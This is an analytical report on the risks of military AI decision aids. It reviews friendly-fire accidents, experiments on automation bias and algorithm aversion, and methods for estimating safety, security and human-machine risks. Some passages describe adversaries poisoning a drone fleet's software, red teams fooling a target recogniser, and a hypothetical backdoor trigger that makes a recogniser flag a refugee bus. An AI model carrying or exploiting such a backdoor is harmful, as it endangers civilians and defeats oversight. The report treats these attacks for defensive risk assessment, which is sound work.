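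However, Kahn and colleagues also write that the crew did not seem to recognise what AEGIS was showing, and people can only reject information they have taken in. News reports at the time described misreading rather than distrust. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* attributed the errors to sailors under the pressure of combat.

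Official investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misinterpret evidence that doesn't fit. Ding reports that later studies instead blamed too much information and awkward displays. The AEGIS screen showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out in their heads or on paper by comparing readings taken at different times. They may also have confused altitude with range. If an aircraft climbed from 10,000 to 12,000 feet while its distance from the ship shrank from 12 to 10 miles, an operator who mistook range for altitude would report a descent.

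Another explanation is that the crew asked about the wrong aircraft. According to a reconstruction that Ding cites, AEGIS first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, a number entered by the *Sides*. By the time the *Vincennes* crew asked for an update on 4474, the computer had given that number to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, the crew accepted a correct answer about a different aircraft, and the system did not alert them that the number had changed.

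The crew's handling of the IFF evidence was closer to rejecting what the system reported. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how an operator picked up a military IFF code from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and wrongly linked it to the airliner. The ship also detected the airliner's civilian code, but the officer in charge of air defence discounted it because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable crossed time zones and the airliner was late.

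The officer therefore discounted one correct piece of evidence, but for a specific reason and not from a general distrust of computers. Altitude made the aircraft look like an attacker, and here the sources better support a failure to take in the information than a decision to discount it. Calling the accident algorithm aversion goes beyond this evidence. It was a failure of human–machine interaction, but partly one of design, and if the track numbers did change unannounced, the software would need fixing as well as the training.

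### Why a human in the loop doesn't remove the risk

Military writers call an operator who makes the main decisions "in the loop", and one who only monitors the system but can intervene "on the loop". Governments often propose keeping a person in the loop as a safeguard. Its effectiveness depends on whether that person has time to think and has evidence that the machine hasn't used.

In a hypothetical example, software wrongly labels ten of every 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. An operator who can check an independent source, such as a flight plan or a call to headquarters, might catch nine of the ten errors, while an operator who sees only the software's conclusion might catch one. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second results in nine wrongful engagements instead of one.

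The crew that shot down the Tornado was close to the second arrangement. They checked the IFF before firing, but the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the check largely repeated the computer's evidence. A working link to headquarters might have given them new evidence. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

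On the *Vincennes*, people were in control throughout and made errors of their own. The Navy's preference for human judgement hasn't prevented similar accidents since. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to the Navy investigation described in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some systemic.

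Rare errors also matter more when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. In 30 days in 2003, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one for every 20,500 sorties, though many of those flights may never have come within a Patriot's range. The two aircraft were 18 per cent of the eleven targets the batteries engaged. An operator who had seen thousands of aircraft pass safely could still believe the system almost infallible.

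### What training, displays and doctrine can do

Training can teach operators where a system fails. Hawley argues that crews should learn on difficult cases that force them to question the computer, because crews who practise only set drills become brittle in the same way as the software. Before 2003 the Army had instead trained Patriot officers mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

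The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become much longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Simulators help only if they include the unusual situations where a crew would have to step in, which are the hardest to design.

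Better displays can prevent some errors without requiring more skill. An arrow showing that the Iranian airliner was climbing would have saved the *Vincennes* crew from having to calculate this, and an alert could have warned them that a track number had changed. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, argued unsuccessfully for a display of the rate of climb or descent while AEGIS was in development in the 1970s. Ding blames a development process in which contractors wrote detailed requirements first and most operators tried the system only when it was too late to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract.

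Ding gives the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as an example of a better method. The Air Force developers of the planning software worked closely with its users, and when a surge of flights overloaded it, they made several repairs within 12 hours. This is only modest evidence that the method would work for weapons, because it comes from one operation and an error in a flight schedule is easier to correct than a mistaken missile launch.

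Before any alert appears, doctrine determines how much a crew relies on the system. Automatic firing makes sense against a large missile attack, when people would be too slow to approve each shot, but much less sense when many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Commanders could match the firing mode to the threat, but they would need to change it as the threat changed and make sure that everyone who gave orders knew which mode was on.

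Militaries can also overcorrect. After the F-18 shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, although no more missiles came. Before the order, the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

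## Experiments on how people use AI advice in military tasks

Experimenters can measure how often people follow bad advice or ignore good advice by giving many people the same task and deciding in advance when the advice will be wrong. An accident shows only how one crew handled one set of evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, distinguishes over-reliance from under-reliance. One person can show both in the same session, so researchers need a separate error rate for each.

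### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest of these experiments, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 members of the public in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, all of them adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by checking the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft and its features were partly or wholly hidden.

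In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the opinion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. They also randomized whether the advice was right, so advisers described as extensively tested and trained were no more accurate than those described as still in training, and both were right about half the time.

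Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When advised by an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds. The rate rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the rates were 19, 29 and 22 per cent. They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, beginners trust it too much, and the best informed are more balanced.

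The curve shows how often people switched answers, but a switch can correct an answer or spoil it. A stricter measure in the study's appendix counts only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that better-informed people are better at choosing when to switch. It doesn't show that the least informed were averse to AI, since nobody established how often they should have switched.

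The top of the curve is also based on data from few participants. The background score could range from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31.

People switched most often when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a human. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched for an AI adviser 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

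### West Point cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later used the same task to compare future officers with civilians. In May 2025, the researchers emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their course mark. The comparison group was the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

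To measure automation bias, they used the five easier test rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. They counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because both totals include trials in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half the trials, so the cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 20 times, a rate of about 7.8 per cent. The public received wrong advice about 796 times and followed it 143 times, a rate of about 18.0 per cent.

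Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The estimated probability of following the wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These higher figures are a better measure of how often an operator follows the system when it is wrong, which is what a commander would want to know.

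### What counted as rejecting good advice

The researchers also reported "algorithm aversion", which they defined as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They concluded that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

The published totals suggest that this count includes many trials in which the participant did not reject the AI's advice. According to the paper, the analysis used only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, would produce about 519 trials, and the reported total is 516. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these. The total therefore seems to cover every easy round with AI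 advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant.

If so, the count treats a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer as averse to algorithms:

| First answer | AI advice | What keeping the first answer means | How the study appears to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The two agree | Algorithm aversion |
| Wrong | Right | The person rejects good advice | Algorithm aversion |
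| Right | Wrong | The person rejects bad advice | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong | The two agree on a mistake | Correct rejection |

Another explanation is unlikely. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials. If they had guessed every first answer, that advice would have contradicted them only about 129 times, yet the study counts 229 rejections. Their first answers were actually correct for 77 per cent of the aircraft. At that rate, correct advice would have contradicted them about 59 times, so roughly three-quarters of the supposed rejections would have been agreement. The public's 718 rejections also exceed the maximum of about 398 that would have been possible if they had guessed.

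The similar rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are poor evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI. Both are close to 50 per cent because the AI was right about half the time and most people kept their first answers. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. To find out which group rejected good advice more often, they would need to count only the trials where the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong.

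This problem does not undermine the result on automation bias. A person could switch to a wrong answer only after first giving a right one. The cadets probably gave more right first answers, so they had more opportunities to be misled, but they still switched to wrong answers less often.

### Why the cadets did better

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was leadership alongside machines. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also more excited about AI but less likely to think it was more accurate than people. The experiment compared two existing groups without training anyone, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they can't prove that education caused the difference. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), nonetheless credits the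 cadets' training.

Their regression gives some reason to doubt that AI knowledge was the cause. After accounting for group, neither background in AI nor practice scores significantly predicted whether a person would follow wrong advice, although the cadets had been much better at the task. The public identified 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

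The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become much more familiar. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from their taking the survey later. The cadets also attended an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Surveying American students at civilian universities in the same month as the cadets would have removed several of these differences.

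Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin put more emphasis on another finding, that cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and training and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, though cadets switch less than the public in both.) Paying attention to test results is a good habit with real equipment. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the cadets' response shows that they noticed the label, not that their trust matched the adviser's performance.

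The cadets also switched about as often with AI advice (6.5 per cent of rounds) as with human advice (6.1 per cent), so their low rate of automation bias may reflect a general reluctance to change their minds. The study reports how often people followed wrong advice from the AI but not from a human analyst, so it does not show whether a mistaken analyst would have misled them as often.

A survey on a screen also leaves out much of an operator's job. Every participant who could change an answer had first received advice, so the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, which occur when a system gives no alert. Participants weren't tired or under attack, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

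### Accurate automation and complacency

The aircraft task couldn't test complacency either, because that usually takes a long run of good advice, without visible failures that give users a reason to keep checking. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier research, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

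Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from this that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as accuracy. Lyell and Coiera warn that the studies they reviewed reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control condition. They found the bias in people doing several tasks at once and also in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis where the advice was hard to verify. Identifying a target from a blurred image seems more like such a diagnosis than like watching a dial.

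Wrong advice had a large effect in a medical experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. All the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that early run.

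A more accurate system can still be the better one to buy, even if it makes its operator complacent. Suppose one system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and its wary operator catches six, while another makes two errors and its complacent operator catches neither. Four errors get through with the first system and only two with the second. Complacency matters most when the environment changes or an adversary interferes, because the system may then make many more errors before the operator starts looking for them.

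### What officers say they trust

Senior officers decide which systems an army adopts and how its staff may use them, so their attitudes matter even if they never use the systems themselves. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology used in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, purpose, autonomy, regulation and effect on casualties, so that Lushenko could estimate how each feature affected trust.

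Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes. Civilian deaths affected trust far more than precision did. Trust was 0.31 lower with the most deaths than with the fewest, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale, while the full range of precision changed it by less than half a point.

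Regulation also raised trust, but international rules raised it no more than American ones (0.67 and 0.66). Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is surprising because politicians often justify military AI by pointing to rivals.

These results count against the idea that officers accept AI uncritically. But the officers only rated their trust, and one who says that precision matters may still approve a bad recommendation when anxious and short of sleep in a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce such conditions. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the survey's descriptions concerned technology used by forces in the field. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he reports nearly 100 responses to what appears to be the same survey. They came from a convenience sample, meaning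 officers who were easy to reach and not a representative group.

### Strike decisions with and without AI

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information.

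The researchers call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. The result is important because of the number and background of the participants, but it compares responses to two sources of advice and doesn't show whether the decisions were right. For example, officers who approve 70 per cent of a human analyst's proposed strikes and 60 per cent of a machine's are relatively wary of the machine, but they could still be approving too many from both. Similarly, higher approval after an explanation is an improvement only if the officers should have approved the additional strikes. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explanations also promoted more thoughtful evaluation.

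Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, but fairly argues that lawyers and ethicists have too often assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence. Whether officers accept AI advice may also depend on their orders, because a procedure may require them to accept a system's output even when they distrust it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin classify such a case as a failure by the organisation, not automation bias in the operator.

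AI advice may hardly matter in some situations. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army paper, describes experiments from 2024 in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people were confident in what they could see, the labels had no significant effect for better or worse. The researchers conclude that fears and hopes about such software may both be premature. Their finding doesn't extend to an operator looking at a blurred image from a distant drone, who has much less independent evidence and more reason to rely on the label.

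### Why reducing one error may not reduce the other

If an army tells operators to be more suspicious of AI advice, they may reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and an operator accepts 76 of the right ones and ten of the wrong ones. After a lecture on automation bias, the operator accepts only 60 of the right ones and four of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has fallen from ten errors to four, but under-reliance has risen from four to 20. If the right recommendations that the operator rejected were warnings of incoming missiles, the lecture may have made the crew less safe.

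To reduce both errors, the operator has to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Independent evidence can help, as it can in air defence. Explanations might also help, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The design methods that worked best against automation bias encouraged users to check the output independently.

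The experiments so far support treating over-reliance and under-reliance as separate problems, mainly because people tend to make different errors in different tasks. Radiologists followed bad suggestions much of the time, while Israeli personnel were warier of a machine than of a human analyst. The West Point study gives good evidence that one group can over-rely less than another, but its count of rejected advice is too unreliable to show whether the groups also differed in under-reliance. Armies that test their own training could avoid that problem by recording each operator's answer before the advice appears, then reporting separately how often wrong advice led operators to change a right answer and how often right advice failed to correct a wrong one.

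## How risk analysis measures and tests each category

Before an army uses a target recogniser, it needs to know how often the software will be wrong, how often operators will notice, and how an enemy could cause more errors or make them harder to notice. Safety, security and human–machine interaction risks each need a different way of estimating the probability of harm. Engineers can count a recogniser's errors in snow and expect a similar rate next winter, but enemies adapt, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. An operator's error rate depends partly on the system they are supervising, so testers have to measure the two together.

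### Failure rates and what they leave out

If a recogniser makes 50 errors on 1,000 test images, a reasonable estimate of its error rate in use is 5 per cent, as long as the test images resemble the ones it will receive. Measuring rare failures takes far more tests. Software that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Passing all 300 tests therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but not a much stronger one. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, and they would have to start again whenever engineers retrained the model.

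Finding realistic test data can be harder than running enough tests. The Naval Postgraduate School report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) gives the example of software that looks for periscopes in surveillance footage. Almost all the footage shows empty sea, and a navy can't collect many varied pictures of enemy periscopes before a war. Simulated pictures help, but nobody can be sure that they resemble footage from a real conflict.

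An average error rate can also hide complete failure on one group. In another of their examples, software that identifies aircraft parts sees mostly parts from aeroplanes, so it could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well overall. Testers can avoid this by reporting a separate error rate for each group that matters. Someone who knows the job has to choose the groups, because no algorithm can find the right ones from the data alone.

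Out-of-distribution testing measures how well a system performs in conditions missing from its training data. Engineers might remove every snowy image from the training data, then test the model on snow, and do the same with smoke and dust. If accuracy falls by 38 percentage points in snow and 13 in smoke, they have some idea of how much an unfamiliar condition can reduce accuracy, but they still don't know how large the drop will be in a condition they haven't tested.

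Because such tests can't cover everything, engineers may promise only that a system is safe under stated conditions, and add a monitor that warns the crew when those conditions no longer hold. Kroll and Berzins call this conditional assurance. It works well in a factory, where the owner controls the surroundings. But in war an enemy may deliberately create the excluded conditions, so the crew also needs a plan for responding to the warning.

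Testers can also learn from failures in service if someone records them. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal for the US defence bill for fiscal year 2027, under which Pentagon staff and contractors could report AI systems that caused unintended harm, could foreseeably have caused it, or operated outside approved limits. To calculate a failure rate from these reports, analysts would also need to know how often people used each system, because ten errors in 1,000 uses are much more worrying than ten in a million.

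### An opponent who studies the defence

Security analysts often use a formula with three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that an attack is attempted, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. If an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of trying to poison a drone fleet's software this year, an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would destroy 40 drones, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 drones.

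In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticised the use of this formula to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure against terrorists, partly because it ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose half of all days are foggy, and attacks on a drone base succeed 90 per cent of the time in fog and 10 per cent in clear weather. The average vulnerability is 50 per cent. If the enemy attacks on one day in ten, the formula gives a 5 per cent daily chance of a successful attack. But if the enemy attacks only in fog, it attacks on one foggy day in five, and the true chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9 per cent.

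Cox also objects that analysts can't add up risks estimated this way. If two radars cover the same airspace, losing either one does little harm, so each gets a low score, but the sum of those scores understates the harm of losing both. A commander also can't use the scores alone to decide where to spend money, because a large risk may cost much more to reduce than a smaller one.

His most serious objection concerns the threat factor, which treats an enemy's decision as a chance event. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An enemy who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are unlikely to work. The enemy chooses the third, so the attacks ranked as most likely never happen. A different enemy,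 unsure what will work, might choose whichever attack the defender rated most likely to succeed. That would confirm the ranking even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can strike one of two targets, such as port cities. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success at port A and a 60 per cent chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 at one port, or split the budget and reduce it to 200,000 at each.

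If the attacker knows only what the defender knows, it will choose B, so the whole budget should go to defending B. Splitting the budget is better if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

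Even accurate records of past attacks can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox invented these figures to show how:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works nearly twice as often as attack A for both kinds of attacker. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will therefore strengthen the defences against A. If elite attackers respond by switching to B, they will succeed more often than before.

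Cox recommends modelling the decisions of both sides. The defender works out the enemy's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. When the defender doesn't know what the enemy has learned, Brown and Cox suggest limiting the harm in the worst case. In the ports example, that means splitting the budget, because a successful attack could then kill at most 200,000 people instead of a million.

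These criticisms are about terrorism, but they apply to any opponent who can study a defence, including an army that has captured a drone. They prove that the formula can mislead, but not that it usually does. Brown and Cox accept that concentrating on port B is right if the attacker's research can't reveal much. They were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula and called expected losses "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Modelling the enemy's response also involves guesswork about what the enemy wants and can do.

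Red-teaming replaces part of that guesswork with evidence. If a red team with two weeks and a copy of the recogniser fools it in 30 of 40 attempts, the army learns something about its vulnerability to an enemy with similar skill, time and access, but not whether any enemy will try. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since another team might have found a way in. Once engineers fix the weakness, they need a second test by people who know about the fix, because a real enemy would adapt to it.

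### Testing people and machines together

Human reliability analysis, a method widely used in nuclear power, breaks a task into steps and estimates the chance of error at each. For example, an operator has to open the video and then recognise the mistake to catch a wrong alert. If operators recognise 80 per cent of mistakes in the videos they watch, one who opens every video catches 80 per cent of wrong alerts, while one who opens half of them catches 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent. Analysts adjust the figures for conditions such as fatigue, time pressure and a confusing display.

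Risk analysis must also account for how one person's errors affect another's. If two operators each miss 20 per cent of wrong alerts and work independently, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If the second operator always accepts the first's judgement, both will miss 20 per cent. Assuming independence can therefore greatly overstate how much safety a second person adds.

An error rate measured in a power station's control room may not apply to a missile crew under fire, so armies need to run exercises with their own crews. Testers can insert wrong alerts at unpredictable times, leave out some correct ones, and record which information the operator opened before deciding. They can then measure both errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong alert, and errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because no alert appeared.

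Complacency is harder to test. If a crew receives only one wrong alert every ten shifts, testers would need about 300 shifts to observe 30. They could save time by making one alert in ten wrong, but a crew that sees so many mistakes will probably become more watchful. Testers would then underestimate how often the same crew misses a wrong alert after months of mostly correct ones.

A good test result may also apply only to one crew and its routines. Kroll and Berzins describe software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Doctors first praised it for improving detection, but such tools worked less well in other hospitals, or in the same hospital over time. Investigators suggested several reasons, including differences in how medical teams made and recorded decisions. An army could have the same problem when a recogniser tested by one brigade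 goes to another that divides the work differently.

### When two causes multiply

Testing two faults separately can miss how much harm they do together. Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 objects, of which 900 are civilian, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones as military, producing 45 false alerts. An operator who checks every alert and catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves nine wrongful approvals. An operator who checks only half the alerts, with the same accuracy, leaves 27. If distribution shift triples the false alerts to 135, the operator who checks them all also leaves 27. If both faults occur together, 81 wrongful approvals remain.

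| | Operator checks every alert | Operator checks half |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual conditions (45 false alerts)** | 9 wrongful approvals | 27 wrongful approvals |
| **Distribution shift (135 false alerts)** | 27 wrongful approvals | 81 wrongful approvals |

With both faults there are 81 wrongful approvals, 72 more than with neither. The shift and the careless operator would each add 18 on their own, and the other 36 happen only because the two faults occur together. If engineers studied the shift with a careful crew, and psychologists studied the crew in good weather, each group would report 18 extra errors. Adding their results would give 36, half the actual increase.

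Correcting the shift would prevent 54 of the 72 errors, and so would making the operator check everything. These two groups of 54 have 36 errors in common, so dividing the 72 between safety and human–machine interaction requires a further rule. An investigator could split the shared errors equally, which would bring each fault's total to 36, but that is a convention for sharing blame.

One fault can also cause the other. Suppose the recogniser correctly flags 90 of the 100 military vehicles, and the operator normally receives 135 alerts in total, with just enough time to check them all. The shift raises the number of alerts to 225, and the operator can check only 60 per cent of them. If they approve the rest unchecked, they catch about 65 of the 135 false alerts and wrongly approve about 70. The operator is working just as hard but wrongly approves almost eight times as many alerts as before.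 Rejecting every unchecked alert would prevent many of these errors, but it would also reject 36 real targets.

An average error rate measures the risk to an object picked at random, but it can badly understate the risk to one picked by an attacker. In the usual conditions, with a careful operator, nine of 900 civilian objects receive a wrongful approval, a rate of 1 per cent. Now suppose an enemy has planted a backdoor that makes the recogniser flag any vehicle with a certain symbol. The enemy paints the symbol on one bus full of refugees on the morning of ceasefire talks, when the operator has too many alerts to check. A wrongful approval for that bus is close to certain, yet the overall count rises only from nine in 900 to ten, which an analyst would put down to chance.

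### How defence bodies assess the risks

The TAID Working Group's annex for the European Defence Agency lists risks in the order in which they arise, from design and training to use. For each risk, it gives the likely damage, qualities to measure and possible remedies. For example, if test data don't resemble the real world, it recommends collecting data in varied light and from different sensor positions, testing with blurred images, and detecting unfamiliar inputs once the system is in service. It also advises adapting measures to the task, since one misread frame may not matter in a video but does matter if the system takes only a single picture.

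The annex is a useful checklist, but it sets no pass marks and covers operators only briefly. Its main entry on operators is the loss of skills through relying on AI, which it suggests measuring by "transparency". Transparency is a quality of the software, and operators of a transparent system could still forget how to work without it. The annex's remedy is to train crews both with and without the system, which suggests that a better measure would be how well they perform when it is switched off.

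The main American standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, dates from 1969. The current version is revision E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012), as amended by Change 1 (Department of Defense, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). Hales (2023) reported in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that Change 1 added the reduction of civilian harm to the standard's aims and requirements. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that revision F would follow if senior officials approved. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited revision E in its safety instructions.

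Under the standard, a programme rates each hazard for severity and probability, then looks up the pair in a matrix that gives a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. If such an accident is unlikely but possible during the system's life, the risk is serious. If its probability is below about one in a million, the risk is still medium. The hazard keeps a risk level unless it is removed altogether, which training or warnings can't do.

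The standard treats software differently because its probability of failure "cannot be based on historical data". Programmes instead consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. If an autonomous system could kill, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out thorough safety testing, or else record the risk as high. If a person must complete each command and there are independent safeguards, the programme may leave out the code analysis, but it must record the risk as serious if it skips any of the other work.

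This approach avoids inventing a probability, but it depends on the safeguards working in practice. If operators approve alerts without reading them, the software has had less scrutiny than it needs. Analysing code also reveals less about a model that learned from examples. Kroll and Berzins point out that such a model has no explicit specification to check its behaviour against.

The standard largely excludes attacks because it defines a mishap by unintentional harm. For attacks, American agencies use a Risk Management Framework that NIST wrote for information systems. An organisation judges how much damage a breach would do, selects and tests protections, obtains a senior official's authorisation and then monitors the system. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) applied this framework to AI aids for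 air and missile defence. Its scenarios included crews who distrusted the AI and a ship whose software had learned from faulty data, and it rated each failure mode as low, moderate or high risk.

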